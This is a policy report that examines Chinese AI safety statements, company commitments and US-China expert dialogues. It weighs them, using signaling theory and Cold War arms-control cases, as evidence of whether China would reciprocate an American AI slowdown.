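# Chinese AI safety statements, company commitments and unofficial dialogues with the West: what they say and what they predict

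## Who speaks for whom in Chinese AI

Since 2023, senior Chinese computer scientists have signed a series of statements with Western colleagues warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. Chinese AI companies have signed safety commitments, and Chinese and American experts have met in unofficial dialogues alongside their governments' talks. In Western debates about slowing AI development, people cite all of this as evidence of what "China", meaning the Chinese government and Chinese developers, would do if American developers slowed down. But the same statement can have very different consequences depending on whether a professor, a company founder or a minister signs it. This section therefore explains who holds which powers before the report turns to what they said.

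### Three tracks of diplomacy

Diplomats classify meetings between rival countries by whether the participants have a government mandate. In Track I, officials negotiate for their governments and can commit them. In Track II, the participants are experts without a mandate, such as professors, think-tank staff and retired officials. Because they don't speak for their governments, they can try out ideas that would be too risky for a minister to raise, but nothing they agree on is binding. Track 1.5 mixes such experts with serving officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity.

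One Track II dialogue on AI is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of government-linked Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which Chinese and Western scientists meet and sign a joint statement, are also Track II. These labels describe participants' authority, which is a poor guide to their influence, since a professor without any mandate may brief a minister the following week.

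### Four groups and what each can decide

The scientists who sign international statements mostly work at universities, especially Tsinghua, and state-backed laboratories. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) builds large models and also convenes meetings, including the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, which it co-hosted. Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support Chinese industry, but its researchers have also written safety benchmarks, including one that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, the best-known voice on AI risk is Zeng Yi, a professor at its Institute of Automation. These scientists decide what they research and sign, and the heads of BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory have a say over what those laboratories train, but none of them can stop a company from training a model.

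Each company can speak for itself, since it decides what to train, which tests to run, when to release a model and whether to publish the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. Many Chinese developers publish them. Anyone can then run or change these "open-weight" models, and the developer cannot recall them. The recurring names are DeepSeek, which grew out of a quantitative hedge fund; the internet giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance; and the younger firms Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad), Moonshot and StepFun.

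*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the American frontier, which is largely a contest among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with a Chinese field in which dozens of companies produce competitive models. One of these companies is Meituan, a food-delivery business, which released a model in June 2026 trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month the model had reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul writes about competitiveness, but the number of companies also affects how a slowdown could happen. Three American chief executives could in principle bring about most of a slowdown between them, whereas a promise by China's three most safety-minded companies would leave dozens of others free to carry on. A voluntary slowdown in China is therefore much less plausible than one the state imposes.

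Some bodies that sit between the companies and the ministries write tests and standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has evaluated AI systems as a third party since 2018, and it manages the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), through which it gathers companies' safety commitments. Elmgren and Guest think this role probably gives CAICT considerable influence over the industry. They also point out that companies have a commercial reason to take its tests, because a good score helps sell their products. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 that lists loss of human control among the risks. Such bodies can shape what counts as normal practice and draft text that a regulator later makes compulsory,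 but they can't make it compulsory themselves.

Above them are the Communist Party, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the ministries and regulators under it. Only this group can bind every developer at once or promise another government anything. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists regulations on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The last of these obliges providers to assess their own systems, chiefly to keep politically sensitive content out. There is little doubt that Beijing can regulate AI quickly when it wants to. So far it has mostly wanted to control content, and since 2023 it has also wanted economic growth. The final text of the generative AI rules was less restrictive than the draft and gave development equal weight with safety.

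### Experts who are half officials

Chinese academics, such as professors at Tsinghua, are less independent of the state than Western readers tend to assume. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China, often as advisers to senior party leaders. University presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones, and the state pays for laboratories such as BAAI. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who has signed IDAIS statements, advises the State Council and chaired the science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee for AI governance. Company founders can have access to leaders too. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping within weeks of the release of the company's R1 model in January 2025.

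Fu Ying's career shows how little formal categories help in working out who speaks for whom. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds the dialogue with Brookings. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. She is also honorary chair of the Tsinghua institute on AI governance that Xue Lan heads. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. Its website did not mention Fu, but she wrote an opinion piece about the launch for the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper with many foreign readers.

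Formally, a meeting with Fu is Track II, because Fu holds no government office. But Fu is a former vice minister, and outsiders cannot tell which of Fu's statements anyone in government has cleared. An American participant would therefore be unwise to treat Fu as a private citizen or to report Fu's views as the foreign ministry's position. Singer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about CnAISDA as a whole: its leaders credibly claim the government's support, but the exact relationship is unclear. They think the vagueness is deliberate. It lets the government take credit for what such people say or disown it.

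The line between scholar and businessman is just as blurred. In June 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) identified Tang Jie as the founder of Zhipu and reported that he made the forecast in its title during an exchange with Elon Musk. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily quoted Tang as a Tsinghua professor of computer science on how far the country still had to go in chips and basic research. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only one of the articles would misjudge Tang's interests.

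Public statements are a filtered sample of what Chinese experts think, because the party manages public speech closely and a scientist who openly attacked a leadership priority would risk their career. Warnings about AI in general are evidently allowed. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told a large AI conference in Shanghai in 2024 that humanity would not survive advanced AI if it did nothing, and Xi has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. Demanding that DeepSeek stop training its next model would be riskier. A published warning shows that the authorities tolerate it, not that they agree with it, and experts' silence on Chinese policy shows almost nothing about their views.

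### A slowdown, and four predictions about it

A slowdown is a deliberate cut in how fast frontier AI capabilities advance. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A slowdown is unilateral when one side makes it without a matching promise from the other. A Chinese laboratory that falls behind because it cannot buy chips does not count, since the delay is not deliberate. Extra safety testing counts only if it delays more capable models.

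People who cite Chinese safety statements often slide between four predictions:

- Chinese experts share the worry about catastrophic risks from AI.
- Chinese companies will test their models more for dangerous capabilities.
- The Chinese state will regulate frontier AI because of those risks.
- China would slow down if others did.

Each of these claims could be true while the next is false. Experts can worry sincerely under a government that has other priorities. Companies can run more tests and release the model anyway. A state can regulate a technology and promote it at the same time, as Beijing did with generative AI in 2023. In *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the Associated Press described the United States and China as racing to build stronger models while each voiced concern about them.

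The prediction about slowing down is also the only one about a situation nobody has yet observed. It is ambiguous, because China might join a mutual slowdown with inspections but refuse to follow a unilateral American one. A statement by Chinese scientists in favour of international coordination is relevant to the mutual case, but much less so to the unilateral one, where the American side has already given up its leverage.

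### How far behind China is

The effect of an American slowdown depends on how far behind China is when it starts. If Chinese developers keep their pace and American developers halve theirs, the Chinese gain half a month on the leaders every month and catch up after twice the original lag. That would take six months if they started three months behind, or fourteen if they started seven behind. This simple calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. To the extent that it does, catching up takes longer.

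If the leader slows down unilaterally, a follower can catch up, but it loses that chance if it slows down too. When two rivals are level, neither has ground to recover, but either could take the lead by carrying on while the other slows, and both have as much reason to fear an uncontrolled race. A follower also gives up little by agreeing never to build a system with a certain dangerous ability while only the other side's models are close to having it.

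Estimates of how far Chinese models now trail American ones range from a few weeks to most of a year. The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. On cybersecurity tasks, the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for the same model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, according to figures published in July in the newsletter Import AI (2026). That lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

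Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3. It ranked ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Later tests did not fully support the Axios headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). When the two government institutes set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks that involved turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what code the target runs, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20. These results are preliminary and cover only one field, though one where long chains of reasoning matter.

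Percentages make the gap look smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3 percent in the autumn, down from 9 percent in May. It also cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7 percent in March. The two sources clearly use different measures, since otherwise the gap would have tripled between March and May. Stanford's comparison uses Arena scores, as Fortune (2026) explained, and a percentage of an Arena score means little because the scale has no natural zero. The gap in points is more informative. In May 2023 GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by about 300 points, which under the usual formula for such ratings means that users would prefer its answer about 85 times in 100. If the top score this March was near 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and users would prefer the leading model's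 answer about 56 times in 100. Most users would hardly notice that difference on everyday questions, but Chinese models could still lag by many months on tasks that take an expert a day.

Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, recently told China Daily that China lags in AI by two to three months. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For December 2026, the best estimate seems to be three to nine months on demanding work, with the middle of that range more likely than either end. Chinese companies are also held back by a lack of computing power. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone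 spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax combined. China's progress may also depend partly on distilling the models it is trying to match.

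## What a scientist's statement can tell about a state: theory and Cold War cases

The size of the gap determines how quickly Chinese developers could catch up if American developers slowed down. Whether the Chinese government would let them catch up is a separate question, and people disagree about how much the statements of Chinese scientists and officials reveal about it.

### The hopeful argument and the sceptical one

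A short memo, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), is a good example of the hopeful argument. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a stake in China being willing to agree to one. It issued the memo in April 2026 and updated it in July and October. The memo quotes Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists and presents their words as "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". Almost everything else in it is quotation, so readers have to supply the steps of the argument themselves. They are roughly these:

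1. The speakers mean what they say.
2. They speak for the Chinese government, or they can change its mind.
3. A government that shares their worry wants to coordinate with other governments.
4. A government that wants to coordinate would hold back its own developers if other governments did the same.

It is plausible that the scientists, at least, are sincere. Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. In April 2026 Zeng told a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. A pretence would be hard to keep up for that long. The memo also relies more on official sources than on scientists. In the October version, eight of the 13 items come from Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping, diplomats or official bodies. The other five come from scholars, and four of those involve Zeng.

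The officials ask for UN rules, warning systems and cooperation. Only Zeng's signature on a March 2023 open letter concerns slowing or pausing AI development. A government could sincerely want a UN body on AI, and a large say in it, and still refuse to slow its own companies.

Sceptics point out that no Chinese professor can bind the government, so the government loses nothing when one signs a statement. The signatories are also a selected group, because organisers invite scientists who already worry about AI, and Chinese scientists stay away if they expect signing to cause them trouble at home. The government also benefits from these statements whether or not it agrees with them, since they make China look responsible abroad. If all this is right, the statements would have appeared whether or not China was willing to slow AI development, so they are weak evidence that it is.

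AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published after the Shanghai AI conference of July 2025, supports part of this. It describes CnAISDA as mainly representing China in international discussions, with no staff or budget of its own, and argues that Chinese policy puts growth ahead of frontier safety. But it reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful planning ministry, publicly confirmed that CnAISDA has the government backing its leaders claim.

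A scientist's statement could help predict what a state will do because the government may agree with it and so have approved it, or because the scientist may be able to persuade a government that doesn't agree yet. Game theorists have studied how far to believe someone who has an interest in being believed, and political scientists have studied when experts persuade governments.

### When cheap talk is informative

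Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be checked. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) argues that such messages can still be informative, though some economists had concluded that they must be worthless. In its example, a company called Rayco has two jobs to fill, one of them demanding, and only the applicant, Sally, knows how able she is. If an able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and a less able Sally would hate it, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, Sally will claim high ability whatever the truth is, and her claim is worthless. In a middle case, taken from earlier work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, Sally would like to exaggerate a little but not a lot, and Rayco can believe a vague claim from her but not a precise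 one.

So a message's credibility depends on whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it even if it were false. Farrell and Rabin call a message "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. They call a promise "self-committing" if the speaker has a reason to keep it once the listener believes it.

A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two colleagues each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack off. If only one slacks off, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each does better by slacking off, whatever the other does, so no promise to work hard is believable.

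In Farrell and Rabin's stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag does best to hunt it too, so a promise to hunt the stag is self-committing. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt the stag, because 8 is better than 7, so the promise is not self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin find the same structure when one of two competing firms tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine."

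That offer closely resembles a proposal for a mutual slowdown in AI. Suppose Beijing says that it would slow down if Washington did. If the Chinese government has the stag hunter's preferences, it would rather slow down together than race, and it will keep its word. If it has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, it will use the time to catch up. In both cases it would like the Americans to believe the message. The Americans therefore can't tell from the message alone which preferences it has, and they would need to know this before slowing down unilaterally.

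Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk still helps the hunters cooperate to catch the stag. They point out that antitrust law restricts competitors from discussing prices, presumably because such discussions work. If both governments would prefer a mutual slowdown to a race, talking about it probably makes it more likely, but they would have to talk before either has slowed down.

Scientists' joint statements mostly make claims about the world, such as "AI systems could escape human control", rather than promises. Chinese and Western scientists have largely the same interest in getting these claims right, and they can check each other's arguments. Even non-binding statements convey information well under those conditions, so a joint statement is decent evidence that Chinese experts worry about catastrophic risk. It is much weaker evidence that their government would slow AI development if the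 United States did.

### Costly signals, and who pays for them

A signal is costly if sending it would be expensive for someone who didn't mean it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek) adds two more. The sender pays installment costs over time after making the commitment, and pays reducible costs up front but can recover some of them later. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made senders more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

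In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these four mechanisms to AI. A government that builds large facilities for testing models sinks costs. Long-term verification, such as tracking the AI chips in data centres, imposes installment costs. Investing in models whose workings people can understand is a reducible cost. CSET also counts public commitments to test models as tying hands.

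That last item is less convincing for China. Chinese voters can't remove a leader who breaks a public promise, and the party strongly influences how the press reports a change of course. A Chinese leader might still face consequences abroad or within the party leadership, but outsiders can't easily judge how serious they would be. A commitment from a professor doesn't bind the government. Any penalty for signing falls on the professor, so the commitment is evidence of the professor's beliefs, not the government's.

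A commitment is evidence of sincerity only if it is harder for a pretending government to make than for a sincere one, so spending a lot of money isn't enough. China could spend heavily on testing facilities and still race to build more advanced AI, since good tests also help developers build better products. Letting foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centres would be far more awkward for a government that planned to cheat than for one that didn't.

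Even a good signal may fail to convince the people it is meant for. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon report a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sinking costs and tying hands affected how determined the politicians thought another state was, but how credible they found the signals varied a good deal with their general outlook on foreign policy. American officials might likewise disagree about whether a Chinese concession is credible.

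### How experts change a government's mind

Political scientists have a name for groups of experts who shape policy across borders. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special journal issue on the subject, called them epistemic communities. By Haas's definition, such a community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
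- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a policy project they pursue together

Haas thinks these communities gain influence when leaders are uncertain, often after a crisis. Leaders who don't understand a problem can't tell what their interests are, so they ask experts. The experts explain the problem's causes and likely consequences, which rules out some options and makes others look attractive. If members of the community then get posts in ministries or international bodies, their views become part of how those institutions work and can outlast the crisis.

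But Haas also says that some leaders consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can blame the experts if it fails. Even these experts, he adds, sometimes push policy further than the leaders intended. The distribution of power between states also limits what any group of experts can achieve. So the sceptics are right that a government may use its experts for show, but that doesn't prove the experts have no effect.

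The Chinese and Western scientists who sign statements on AI fit most of this definition. They share values and a project, and they read the same papers. They fit it least well on shared beliefs about causes, because AI researchers as a whole still disagree about how likely a loss of control is. A leader who dislikes the signatories' advice can therefore find a respectable expert who disagrees with them. Haas's point about posts is encouraging in China's case, since some of the signatories already advise the government.

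*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), in the same journal issue, examines nuclear arms control. Adler found that the decisive group was national rather than an international circle of scientists. American strategists and scientists developed a theory of arms control, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the 1972 missile-defence treaty. If AI follows this pattern, Western ideas about safety might reach Beijing more through an official American proposal than through joint statements.

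The evidence for these ideas doesn't justify the confident terms used to describe them. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on epistemic communities consists of single case studies and concentrates on scientists. A collection of such studies can show how experts influence a state, but not how often they fail to.

### A worked example

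An example with illustrative numbers helps show how much a statement should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China would reciprocate an American slowdown. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

Chinese scientists then sign a joint statement. Suppose the chance of such a statement is 90 percent if China would reciprocate and 60 percent if it wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, which raises the odds that China would reciprocate from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of 27 percent. Now suppose the Chinese government instead does something harder, such as admitting inspectors, and the chance of this is 60 percent if it would reciprocate and 10 percent if it wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, a probability of 60 percent.

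| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that China reciprocates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 20% |
| One joint statement | 1.5 | 27% |
| One costly act | 6 | 60% |
| Five statements, treated as independent | 7.6 | 65.5% |
| Five statements, with the later four adding little | 1.8 | 31% |

If the same organisers invited many of the same signatories each time, anyone who knew about the first of the five statements could have predicted most of the others, so the later ones add little evidence. The fourth row mistakenly counts all five as separate evidence, which is easy to do with a list of quotations. Multiplying five likelihood ratios of 1.5 then gives more confidence than the costly act does. The last row gives each later statement a likelihood ratio of 1.05, and the result is barely above that for a single statement.

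If a statement is likely whether or not China would reciprocate, its absence would be more informative than its presence. The same numbers give a 10 percent chance of no statement if China would reciprocate and a 40 percent chance if it wouldn't, so the absence of any statement would lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 6. The hopeful side can therefore fairly say that the statements rule out a worse case, in which China won't let its scientists discuss the danger with foreigners at all.

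Hopeful and sceptical readers disagree mostly about whether a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is too low or too high. The Cold War is the best place to look for an answer, because scientists from rival states talked to each other for decades and we now know what their governments did.

### Pugwash and the treaties of 1963 and 1972

The usual precedent is the Pugwash Conferences. They grew out of a manifesto that Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued in 1955, and scientists from both blocs first met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compared the conferences with the International Dialogues on AI Safety and credited them with influencing treaties on nuclear tests, nuclear proliferation and missile defence, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

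The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. According to British Pugwash (2025), a 1962 meeting influenced the treaty because American and Soviet scientists there developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely. But seismic instruments are mainly useful for detecting underground explosions, which the treaty did not ban.

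*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), an account by three physicists who took part in later talks, gives the reasons for that gap. American opponents of a full ban exaggerated how well the Soviets could muffle an explosion in a huge cavern, and the Soviets feared the on-site inspections that Washington demanded. So the scientists had proposed a solution to a problem that the governments then avoided. Their work may still have kept the negotiations going, but governments had other reasons to sign. Radioactive fallout from tests had alarmed the public for years, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the leaders. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, a talk at a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, von Hippel (2025) said that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the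 public is engaged.

The years before this treaty also saw a rare case of reciprocated restraint. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev unilaterally stopped nuclear tests in 1958, and President Eisenhower stopped US tests five months later. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

The evidence that Pugwash influenced policy is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles. The reasoning behind the treaty was that if one side can shoot down missiles, the other builds more of them, and both may end up less safe. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani tested the case for Pugwash's influence claim by claim, relying largely on work by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. Rani found that conversations at Pugwash probably changed some Soviet scientists' minds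 about missile defence and that these scientists then lobbied their government. An American who noticed the change would have had a correct early hint about Soviet policy.

It is less clear that the lobbying changed the outcome. Rani thought it about as likely as not that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits anyway, and concluded that the scientists gave them another reason for a policy they already had strong grounds to favour. An arms-control historian who commented on the study added that the agreement also needed official negotiations and a back channel between Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin. Rani wanted to find out how much such dialogues can achieve at their best, and chose Pugwash because it was probably a big success. The case therefore can't show what a typical dialogue achieves.

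Other assessments are more favourable. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a Soviet physicist who attended the conferences, drafted a report on Pugwash for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The report, quoted in a lecture at ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, lists both treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention among the agreements that came out of Pugwash proposals. Millionshchikov had an incentive to be generous, since he was reporting to the academy on 15 years of meetings. According to EA Forum's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a literature review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in the treaties of 1963 and 1972. That review, *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019), also warns that the conferences are hard to research because they were private and the organisation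 was complex.

### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87

The Soviet Union did unilaterally slow down in the nuclear arms race in the 1980s. On 6 August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests. He at first meant the moratorium to last until the end of that year but extended it through 1986. President Reagan wasn't interested in joining, and the United States kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

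A Soviet analyst who had tried to predict this from the statements of American scientists would have got it wrong. Many prominent American physicists favoured arms control. When Soviet scientists asked in an open letter whether their American colleagues still opposed missile defence, the Federation of American Scientists replied that it wanted the 1972 treaty strengthened. Roughly a million people had gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze of the arms race. The scientists and the marchers were sincere, but the Reagan administration disagreed with them, and it made the decisions on nuclear tests. Sincere statements by experts were a poor guide to what the government would do, even in a democracy where experts could openly campaign against it.

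The talks between scientists produced action as well as statements. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, the American physicist Thomas Cochran proposed that Soviet and American scientists jointly run seismic stations around both countries' main nuclear test sites. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group where Cochran worked, would be the American partner. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, sought government approval over a weekend and then signed. On 9 July American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment and began setting up three stations around the Soviet site.

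This was a costly signal, because a government that planned to test in secret would have had much more to lose from foreign seismometers than one that didn't. Unlike most signatories of international letters, Velikhov was also close to his country's leader. He had accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and had become an adviser to him, so his plans were a fairly good indication of what Gorbachev would accept.

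The United States was slow to respond. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to suspend all but the smallest American nuclear tests as long as the Soviets reciprocated. Von Hippel and colleagues recount that finding enough support in the Senate took another six years. President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992, and negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

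Von Hippel and colleagues give the seismic stations much of the credit for the House vote, but they helped arrange the stations, so they are not neutral judges. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the end of the Cold War had made the decision far easier, so it is hard to say how much the scientists contributed to it. Rani points out that unofficial dialogues tend to flourish when relations are already improving for other reasons, so a dialogue and an agreement can occur together without one causing the other. In this case, Gorbachev's desire for better relations plausibly produced the moratorium, the stations and some of the later agreements.

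The same account also shows that a state may break an official commitment. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, at a site the 1972 treaty didn't allow. Velikhov brought an American delegation to see it in 1987. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began to tear the radar down. The admission came only after the American government had complained and the delegation had seen the site.

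### Biological weapons after 1969

The worst outcome came after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and the United States destroyed its stocks without waiting for the Soviets to do the same. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

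Soviet scientists were among the founders of the secret biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences in 1974, urged the leadership to use the new techniques of genetic engineering for weapons. Millionshchikov had drafted the report that counted the biological weapons treaty among Pugwash's successes for the same academy. An American who judged Soviet intentions by the scientists at international conferences would have seen only the part of Soviet science that the government chose to display. Those scientists were sincere and had probably not heard of the secret work, which might have made them more reassuring.

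Historians disagree about whether the American decision had much to do with the Soviet expansion. Soviet officials seem to have doubted that the Americans had really stopped, so they may not have seen the renunciation as restraint. The expansion also served scientists who wanted money for molecular biology, a field that Soviet politics had held back for decades, and who would have wanted that money whatever Nixon did. The convention had no inspection system, and the case shows that a rival can carry on behind such a treaty, though it doesn't prove that unilateral restraint encourages cheating. Software and training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, so an AI slowdown based on trust could have the same problem.

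### American and Chinese scientists before the test-ban treaty of 1996

In 1988 the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which already met senior Soviet scientists, began regular talks with a group of Chinese scientists who worked on arms control. Some of them came from the nuclear weapons programme. China had little experience of arms-control negotiations at the time. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature.

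This case gives the hopeful view considerable support. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so by accepting a ban China froze a large disadvantage in test data. Evidently, a country that is behind will sometimes accept such a limit. The talks plausibly helped too, by giving Chinese weapons scientists a chance to learn how others thought about verification and about maintaining warheads without tests.

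Researchers disagree about how much this mattered compared with other causes. Some emphasise China's reputation, since France had ended its tests in January 1996 and China was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing. Others think China signed when it did because it had finished the tests it needed for a new generation of warheads. These explanations are compatible, and because the talks were private, it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, though von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

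The timing is the most relevant part for AI. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. China conducted seven more between October 1993 and July 1996, and stopped only when a treaty with international monitoring was about to bind everyone else as well. Someone could have correctly concluded from the scientists' talks that China would eventually accept a ban, but if they had expected China to stop because the Americans had, they would have been wrong for almost four years. The United States could tolerate that delay because it was about 1,000 tests ahead, but its lead in AI is a matter of months.

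## The joint statements of Chinese and Western scientists, 2023 to 2026

The best-known meetings of Chinese and Western scientists on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held five times since October 2023. Each ends with a published statement and a list of names, so anyone can see what the participants agreed to and where they work. By contrast, the American and Chinese scientists who discussed nuclear tests from 1988 onwards did so in private.

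Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin started the series. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Yao, of Tsinghua, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Zhang was president of the internet company Baidu before moving to Tsinghua. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings. The Forum began as a project of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. IDAIS states that the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, which removes one reason to distrust the results.

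### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. FAR.AI organised it with Russell's research centre at Berkeley (CHAI) and the foundation that owns the house. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI said the meeting aimed to prevent worst-case outcomes from AI, including human extinction. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, reported that only some of them signed the statement. The organisers released it on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They didn't report any meeting with Chinese officials.

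CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the joint statement in English and Chinese. The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register all models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Frontier developers would have to accept independent audits, share their risk assessments with the authorities, and tell them in advance how they expected their systems to behave. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to spend at least as large a share on safety research at universities and nonprofits.

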